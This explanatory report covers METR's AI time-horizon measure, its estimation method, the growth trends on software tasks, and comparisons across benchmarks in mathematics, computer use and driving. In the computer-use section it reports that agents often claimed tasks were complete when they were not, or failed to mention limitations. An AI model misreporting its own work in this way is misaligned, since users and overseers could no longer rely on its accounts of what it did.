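# AI time horizons by domain: whether progress on long tasks differs across software, research and other work

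## What is a time horizon, and how fast has it grown on software tasks?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025, with a chart showing exponential growth in time horizons by model release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that *The New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law and that it helped to build support for slowing AI development.

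Nearly all the tasks behind the chart involve software, so it doesn't show whether AI systems have similar horizons in other kinds of work, or whether those horizons grow as fast.

METR wanted a scale that would stay useful as AI models improved. Most tests of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks within a narrow range of difficulty. Once models approach the maximum score on one benchmark, researchers move to a harder one, and scores on the two can't be compared. David Rein, a METR researcher, described this problem in AXRP's *47* (2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast. Human working time offers a common unit because it applies to a three-second question as well as a day of programming. METR also had evidence that length itself matters for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can act over many steps. In its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability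 to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR argued that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills any single step requires.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. This kind of average gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does.
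2. An agent attempts each task several times: about eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure.
3. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

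The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by β.

Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. For the 80% horizon, the log-odds must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times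 shorter than 50% horizons. (In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR uses natural logarithms, and on that scale the same curve has a slope of about 0.87.)

An average success rate of 50% can hide a lot of variation between tasks. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

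To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

### The tasks, and whose time counts

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, supplied 97, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote another 66 that take a person one to 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 could do little else. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, apart from some simple research and reasoning questions.

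One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a tool for simulating financial trades by a factor of 30.

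Rein gave AXRP three reasons for choosing such work. METR studies catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the risks that most concern it depend on AI being skilled at programming, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers have also concentrated on these areas. Finally, a program can check whether code works, but there is no simple automatic way to check whether a short story is good.

The second and third reasons affect how far the trend extends. If developers have put their effort into software, a time horizon measured on software tasks overstates what the same models can do elsewhere, and Rein accepted this as a legitimate concern. He replied that the training methods may be general. In that case, developers could apply them to other work once that became worthwhile, and progress in software would be an early sign of progress in other fields. Testing this requires data from other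 fields as well.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. A set of short, independent tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since the answer to one does not depend on the others.

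The people METR timed on its tasks had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. But they generally worked from the same instructions as the agent, with none of the background that a regular employee builds up. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to make a small set of changes to METR's own code. The contractors took five to 18 times longer. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Two studies of the same agent on the same work could therefore report horizons that differ tenfold if one timed people new to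 the code and the other timed its maintainers.

Some task lengths are expert estimates rather than measurements. METR uses these estimates when nobody attempted a task or too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the current suite in this group. According to METR's March 2026 note, about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Researchers also dispute whether length is a good guide to difficulty.

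### The trend from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The March 2025 paper reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since then. A later revision added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. It put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Because o3's horizon was above the long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up from 2024.

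In January 2026 METR revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them. The doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gives them, changed as follows:

| Models released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
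|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It reused their old values, so both lines start from the same three points. From 2023 on, where METR did retest models, the new suite gives a doubling time about a fifth shorter, because older models scored lower on it and newer ones higher. For example, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

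Some of the fast growth after 2023 may also come from the range of task lengths that models were passing through. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the flat range in 2023, and the leading models had passed the top of it by early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

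During 2026, models began to become too capable for the suite to measure precisely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. It had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once, which left few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. By March, she guessed more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

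With so little data on long tasks, the estimated horizon increasingly depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For a March 2026 note, a METR researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The model's 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

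On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Adding longer tasks may not fully solve the problem, because people usually divide a month of work into smaller tasks. Cotra argues that if agents could do the same, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and the time horizon would stop being informative. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task.

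METR has since turned to new tasks that are longer and harder to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's estimates of the doubling time imply very different growth over a year. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, sevenfold at 131 days, and about seventeenfold at 89 days. The new suite's interval for models since 2023, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to yearly growth of about fivefold to elevenfold. It excludes the long-run rate of 196 days, which points to faster growth since 2023 than over the whole period. The old suite's interval, 129 to 211 days, includes that rate, so the evidence for a speed-up since 2023 depends partly on the choice of tasks.

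### Level and growth

The time horizons for two kinds of work can differ in level, in growth, or in both. Their levels differ if one horizon is longer at the same date, and their growth differs if one doubles faster. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, level is the height of a line and growth is its steepness.

Suppose the best models have a horizon of two hours in software and two minutes in some other field. That is a factor of 60, or about six doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the other field reaches two hours about two years later and stays two years behind. If its horizon doubles only every eight months, it takes nearly four years to reach two hours, and the gap between the fields grows to a factor of 480 after two years.

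The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their absolute length. An error that doubled every human time in the task suite would also double every model's horizon, but it would not change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth estimate could also be biased if stronger workers were given METR's harder tasks, because the recorded times would then be too short only for long tasks, which would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this and has asked METR for it.

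Doubling times depend on the choice of tasks, even within a single field. METR's January revision still covered only software, but it changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A gap of that size between two fields could therefore come from the choice of tasks, even if AI is improving equally fast in both.

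## How do horizons and growth rates compare across nine benchmarks?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng in July 2025, is the first systematic comparison of time horizons across domains. They estimated horizons for mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use and driving, mostly from other groups' published scores. In mathematics, science and programming, the horizons and their growth rates were close to METR's software results. In computer use, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly. These figures cover models available by about mid-2025, and computer use and driving have both advanced since.

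Large differences between domains would not have been surprising. In METR's example, computers surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

### How METR turned published scores into horizons

METR looked for existing benchmarks with some information about how long the tasks take people and with public scores for many leading models. It counts nine, although its appendix describes ten besides METR's own software suite.

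The method uses the same logistic curve as the software study, with a correction for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%, and without a correction it would appear to have a short but real horizon. The standard way to correct for this is to add a term c for the chance of guessing correctly:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

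The other symbols have the same meaning as before. With four answer options, c is 0.25, so a model has a 62.5% chance of correctly answering a question exactly as long as its horizon. METR set c to zero for questions with free-form answers. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, METR used 0.001.

In the software study, METR had a result for every agent on every task. Most public leaderboards give only one percentage for the whole benchmark, so METR needed two ways of fitting the curve.

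Some benchmarks report results for each task or for groups of tasks. For example, LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. METR used maximum likelihood estimation for these benchmarks, which finds the values of h and β that make the published scores most probable.

A single overall score can't determine both h and β. In these cases METR assumed a slope β of 0.6, roughly the average on its software suite, and searched for the h that reproduces the published score. Each trial value of h gives a predicted chance of success on each task, and the average of those chances is the predicted score. A higher h always gives a higher predicted score, so a computer can quickly find the matching value.

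The assumed slope strongly affects the estimated horizon. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model scores 30%. The model's horizon is about 45 seconds with a slope of 0.6, 74 seconds with a slope of 1.2, and 17 seconds with a slope of 0.3. The slope also affects estimated growth, and assuming half the true slope makes growth look twice as fast. If the best score rises from 10% to 40%, the horizon doubles three times at a slope of 0.6 but only one and a half times at a slope of 1.2.

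METR checked the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had detailed results. On its own software suite, the shortcut's horizons were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%. But the shortcut gave faster growth on the other three benchmarks METR checked, which were LiveCodeBench, the AIME and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The true slope on LiveCodeBench was far above 0.6, so the shortcut converted high scores into horizons that were too long. For the AIME, METR thinks the difference probably came from missing data on models from early 2024.

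This matters most for computer use, because METR did not have results for individual tasks on either of its two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. Its finding that horizons grow about as fast in computer use as in software therefore depends on an assumed slope. Some evidence suggests that the real slope is shallower. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on longer computer tasks, classed 44% of the tasks that people find easy as hard for agents. A shallower slope would mean that the horizon had grown faster than METR estimated, but also that the time a task takes people was a poorer guide to whether agents can do it.

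METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. A model that succeeded on 80% of one-minute tasks would succeed on about 48% of one-hour tasks, compared with about 10% at a slope of 0.6. This rule removed Video-MME, a video question-answering benchmark, because questions about longer videos were hardly more difficult.

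METR also left out individual results with slopes below 0.25. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on questions that take experts longer, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well on long questions as on short ones. METR concluded that it could not reliably measure the best models' horizons on this benchmark.

To estimate growth rates, METR kept only models that set a new record and fitted a line whose slope could change at certain points. It then measured how fast the line rose within the benchmark's range of task lengths.

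### Where the human times came from

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | Software and research tasks | Timed attempts, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in existing code | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | Kwa's approximate times when practising for job interviews |
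| MATH | Mathematics contest problems | Kwa's own times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | A harder mathematics contest | Worked out from the exam's rules and estimated success rates |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | Average of times reported by two experts |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from images of the screen | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Operating websites through the page's underlying structure | Published records of people doing the tasks |
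| RLBench | Moving objects with a robot arm | Length of the demonstrations for 18 tasks |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

The group with long horizons consists of METR's software suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond. For three of these five, the figures for how long humans take depend on one person's experience or judgement.

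For MATH, Kwa built a simple timing app and worked through problems without a calculator until he had four examples at each of the five difficulty levels. He got 24 of the 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he put an easy problem at eight minutes, a medium one at 20 and a hard one at 40, and assumed that individual problems take between half and twice that long. He warned that these figures might be wrong if the benchmark now contained more problems from Codeforces, a contest site with much harder questions.

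By Kwa's figures, hard LiveCodeBench problems take five times as long as easy ones. But models' success rates fell as much between the two as they would on METR's software tasks if task length increased about 40-fold. METR suspects that the hard LiveCodeBench problems are harder in ways other than length.

The AIME gives students 180 minutes for 15 questions. Kwa, who had taken it four times at school, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which implies a range of roughly five to 24 minutes. He then adjusted for the chance that a strong contestant, one who scores about 10 out of 15, would answer correctly, which he put at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last.

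METR defines the adjusted length as the total time people would spend if they tried the question one after another until somebody succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a 24-minute question that one person in ten can answer has an adjusted length of about four hours. This is how a three-hour exam can produce horizons of more than an hour for a single question. The adjustment also widens the gap between the shortest and longest questions from 2.3 doublings to about 5.6, so a model that improves from the easiest questions to the hardest appears to have made more than twice as much progress. The adjustment is reasonable, since 24 minutes understates the difficulty of a question that most strong contestants get wrong. But METR did not apply it to its own software tasks, where it thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as a lack of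 effort.

SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long an engineer who already knew the code would need, while METR timed people who were new to it. Newcomers can take many times as long as maintainers, so a horizon of one hour does not mean the same thing on the two benchmarks.

### Levels and growth rates in mid-2025

| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
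|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's software suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science, mathematics and contest programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench | About 50 to 200 minutes, or somewhat more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla FSD | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |
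| Video questions | Video-MME | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR concluded that its software suite was not an outlier. Other kinds of text-based work with clear answers had similar horizons, and software's growth rate was in the middle of the range. METR drew no separate conclusions about SWE-bench Verified or RLBench in its discussion.

Doubling times that range from two to six months imply large differences in annual growth. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. The horizon on Mock AIME, with a doubling time of about three months, was growing about 16-fold a year.

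Time horizons were much shorter for computer use than for software, but there was little sign that they grew at a different rate. METR described computer use as about two years behind. That agrees with the other figures, because a 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take almost two years at four months each. One possible reason for the gap is that agents had poor tools for controlling a computer. In more than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's developers examined, the agent had clicked in the wrong place. METR doubted that poor tools could explain the similar results on WebArena, where agents read a web page's structure instead of looking at an image of it.

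Tesla's driving software shows the clearest difference in growth rate. Its horizon grew about 50% a year, or about 0.6 doublings. METR used data from surveys and tracking apps to calculate the horizon from the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the software gives up control. If failures are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving for a time t without one is exp(−t/m), where m is the average time between failures. This falls to one half when t is about 0.69 times m, so a car that averages one disengagement every 100 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

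That figure measures reliability more than the ability to do long tasks. An hour of driving is largely a series of short problems, and a mistake in one does not make the next harder to solve. In this respect it resembles a set of short tasks, which METR would not count as one long task. The data may also overstate the software's ability, because drivers can choose to use it only where they expect it to work. More importantly, Tesla was probably far behind Waymo, which operates driverless taxis but did not publish the data METR needed. The result may therefore not hold for the best driving systems.

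METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, meaning that doubling times were getting longer. This is fairly weak evidence that growth in every domain is exponential, because most of the benchmarks cover only a few years and a trend line made only from record-setting models can flatten but never fall. Even METR's detailed software data leave the shape of the curve uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to those data. All four described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

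METR nevertheless suggested that domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. A two-minute horizon needs about ten doublings to reach a 40-hour working week. That takes about three and a half years if it doubles every four months, five years if it doubles every six months, and 17 years at Tesla's rate. The forecast therefore depends on short horizons in other domains growing as fast as those in computer use did, and METR had almost no other examples of domains with short horizons.

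### How the choice of benchmarks affects the result

The comparison could include a domain only if somebody had built a benchmark for it and many developers had reported scores. Both conditions favour domains in which AI is improving quickly. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that he and most other benchmark developers mainly make tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do within one or two years. If they judge this correctly, models will pass through the benchmark's whole range of difficulty quickly, and the estimated doubling time will be short. A benchmark on which scores barely moved for five years would attract few new results, and METR would have had little reason to include it.

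Benchmarks also have to be cheap to run and score, which lets developers use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, where they score a model's attempts and strengthen the behaviour that scored well. METR therefore expected benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. It did not know whether time horizons on real work were only shorter by a constant factor or were also growing more slowly.

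Tesla's driving software is the only entry that METR took from everyday use, and it shows the slowest growth. This is what we would expect if benchmarks exaggerated growth, but one case isn't enough to conclude that AI improves more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, especially since driving differs from the other domains in many ways.

The nine benchmarks leave out many kinds of work. METR noted that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks test few of the main skills in either. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, 2026) have since tested models on a much wider sample of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do. The only physical work in METR's comparison was driving and the robot-arm tasks. In his January note, Kwa estimated that Anthropic's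 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Some horizons also fall outside the range of task lengths the models attempted. By Kwa's estimates, LiveCodeBench's problems take between four and 80 minutes, so a two-hour horizon on that benchmark is an extrapolation. Such estimates are unstable because small changes in a high score produce large changes in the horizon. If all of a benchmark's tasks were the same length and the slope were 0.6, a rise in the score from 95% to 98% would triple the horizon, while a rise from 50% to 53% would lengthen it by only about 15%.

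The leaderboards are also incomplete. The earliest model in the LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest in its family. METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would have done much better, and starting the trend from a weak model makes growth look faster. The SWE-bench Verified data omit OpenAI's o1 and o3. Many leaderboards also combine results from agents with different tools and amounts of computing power, so some of the apparent progress may come from better tools.

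A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers of the AI publication Transformer, argued that the nine benchmarks could not confirm the software trend because they had the same flaws: guessed human times, unrealistic tasks, and AI companies training their models aggressively for all of them. This argument casts more doubt on the growth rates than on the horizon lengths. Guessed times are unlikely to make horizons 40 times too short in computer use alone, but training aimed at benchmarks would speed up progress on all of them at once. Similar growth across the benchmarks would then be weak evidence about work that has no benchmark.

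### Errors in human times and the comparison of levels

Much of the comparison depends on how far errors in human completion times can distort a horizon. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis of METR's software data allowed for uncertainty from small numbers of timed attempts, failed human attempts, and tasks whose lengths are only estimates.

Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider but changed doubling times by less than 10%. Horizons would shift more, by a factor of 2.3, if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another.

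A comparison between two domains can contain two such errors. If human times were 2.3 times too long in one domain and 2.3 times too short in the other, the ratio between their horizons would be wrong by a factor of about 5.3. The horizons for science, mathematics and programming mostly ranged from 50 to 200 minutes, a fourfold difference, so METR's data can't show which of these domains has the longest horizon. Errors of this size can't fully explain the gap in computer use, because they would reduce a 40-fold gap only to about eightfold, and a 100-fold gap to about 19-fold.

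The factor of 2.3 may be too small for the other benchmarks. It comes from a suite where METR timed people on most tasks, whereas the times for LiveCodeBench come from one person's rough figures. Different conventions add to the problem. Kwa wrote in a January note for METR that using an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean would raise METR's human times by about 25%. METR also allowed for human failures on OSWorld, MATH and Mock AIME but not on its own suite, where ErnestScribbler estimates that doing so would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

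Errors in task times affect growth rates less, but an error that increases with task length would still distort them. Kwa argued that such an error would matter little for METR's software trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. If the times were correct for the shortest tasks, 2.3 times too long for the longest, and the error rose steadily in between, the range would appear to be 23,000-fold and the number of doublings would be 9% too high.

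The same error would have a larger effect on a benchmark with a narrow range of task lengths. LiveCodeBench's problems differ in length by a factor of about 20. If the longest times were overstated by a factor of 2.3, the measured range would be a factor of 46, and the number of doublings would be 28% too high. Doubling times on the other benchmarks may therefore be less stable than ErnestScribbler found METR's to be.

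Even if the human times were perfect, growth in horizons would be hard to compare across domains. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal increases in the horizon can represent unequal gains in ability even within METR's software tasks. The differences could be at least as large between domains, so a doubling in mathematics may reflect more or less improvement than a doubling in computer use. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting how hard tasks are for AI against how long they take people before interpreting horizons on any new benchmark.

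A more direct solution would be to time similarly skilled people under the same rules in every domain, but this is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which estimates each task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it and converts this into a predicted human time. The method could help place new software tasks on METR's scale, but it is less suitable for comparing domains, because models do badly on some tasks that people do quickly. If models fail at a two-minute computer task, the method could wrongly treat it as a long one, making the gap between computer use and software seem smaller than it is.

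## Are computer use, driving and robotics catching up?

Computer use has caught up on short tasks but not on long ones. In mid-2025, METR estimated its time horizon at one to two and a half minutes, and agents failed more than half the tasks in OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use. By August 2026, the best agents completed at least 86% of them, a larger share than people did. But even the best models usually fail at tasks that take a person an hour or two. There is much less evidence on driving and robotics.

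### Short tasks on a computer

OSWorld gives an agent a written instruction and a Linux desktop inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that researchers can copy and reset. The agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. When it finishes, a script checks whether the files and settings are correct. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one application. WebArena is a similar test that uses self-hosted copies of everyday websites, so the pages stay the same from one test to the next.

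In the first OSWorld evaluation, in 2024, the best model scored 12.24% and people scored 72.36%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). In spring 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the best score at 42.5%, on tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. It expected scores above 85% by the end of that year.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, in June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and a specialised agent system at 90.2%. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the original benchmark, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, but AI systems have clearly closed the gap with people on these tasks.

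Office software shows the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), three models working only from screenshots scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The testers tried several ways to make the tasks harder but found no fair one that separated the top models. They add that scores on other public browser benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

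Scores this high no longer give a usable horizon, because the result depends too heavily on the assumed slope. If every OSWorld task took a person 112 seconds, a score of 86% would imply a horizon of about 15 minutes with METR's assumed slope of 0.6, five minutes with a slope of 1.2, and two hours with a slope of 0.3.

Some of the remaining failures may also come from flaws in the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists common problems including outdated tasks, broken environments and scoring scripts that reject valid solutions. If five of every 14 failures were scoring errors, the 15-minute estimate would rise to 27 minutes.

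### How much did inaccurate clicks matter?

Inaccurate clicks contributed to most of the early OSWorld failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. If inaccurate clicking was what held computer use back, agents should have caught up quickly on short tasks once their clicks improved, and other weaknesses should now limit them on long tasks.

Newer data mostly support this. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into an average of nine steps each, which an agent must complete in order, and assessed whether each action brought the agent closer to completing the next step. Clicks did so 83% to 92.5% of the time for the leading closed models, but only about 40% of the time for two weaker Chinese models, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3. MiniMax M3 often missed what it was trying to click. Dragging is harder, but it has improved quickly too, with the success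 rate rising from 41% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 74% for Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically to use a pointer.

However, accurate clicking isn't enough to finish a task. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both made progress with 83% of their clicks, but Qwen completed only 32% of the tasks, compared with 59% for Gemini.

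Good agents also recover from wasted actions. Opus 4.8 finished 78% of tasks, taking an average of 67 steps per task, and about 90% of its steps made progress. If a single unproductive step ruined a task, it would have finished fewer than one task in 1,000.

Computer-use agents now lose more points by misreading the screen than by misclicking. Artificial Analysis examined why seven models lost points and found that five lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Reading errors, such as misread values, accounted for between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

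### Longer tasks on a computer

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original *OSWorld*. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim using a policy document, an email inbox, bank records and an earlier claim. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Conditions |
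|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark developers' own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% or 44.3% | 68.3% or 77.7% | Two entries with the same settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run on a subset of the tasks |

Both results for Opus 5 come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which doesn't explain why they differ. Steel.dev, a company that tracks these scores, warns that developers have used different task versions and graders, so small differences between models mean little. Agents are also getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

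The developers conclude that agents' failures on these tasks rarely come from being unable to operate the software. More often, agents lose track of instructions, miss messages that arrive while they are working, or submit without checking. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved vendors, but agents kept following the old rules. An analysis of GPT-5.5's attempts found that 83% ended too early or with a false claim of completion, while 20% involved trouble reading or locating things on the screen. Opus 4.7 had trouble with the screen more often, in 46% of its attempts.

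Length also affects success in an unusual way. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none above 163 minutes. The typical task in the second group is roughly four times as long as in the first, but the odds of success are only a little over a third lower. A slope of 0.6 would imply a 70% drop. Each group has only 17 to 25 tasks, so the exact relationship between length and success is uncertain, but many failures on the shorter tasks seem to have little to do with length.

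METR noted in 2025 that two benchmarks in the same domain could give a rough estimate of the slope, so there would be no need to assume one. OSWorld and its successor now make this possible. Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks and 31.4% or 44.3% on the successor's tasks, which take about 1.6 hours. The task lengths are about 5.6 doublings apart, so the slope is 0.43 with the lower score and 0.33 with the higher one. The corresponding 50% horizons are 27 minutes and one hour.

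This estimate treats all the tasks in each benchmark as equally long. It also assumes that the benchmarks differ only in task length, although the newer one has stricter scoring and more complicated tasks. METR warned about this kind of mismatch. Still, the estimate depends less on the assumed slope than one based on OSWorld alone, because Opus 5's score on the longer tasks is closer to 50%.

With the same slopes, the best OSWorld score in spring 2025 corresponds to a horizon of about one minute. The horizon then grew to between 27 minutes and an hour in about 16 months. That is four and a half to six doublings, or one roughly every three months. METR's estimates of the recent doubling time for software are 89 to 131 days, so computer use has grown about as fast as software and possibly a little faster.

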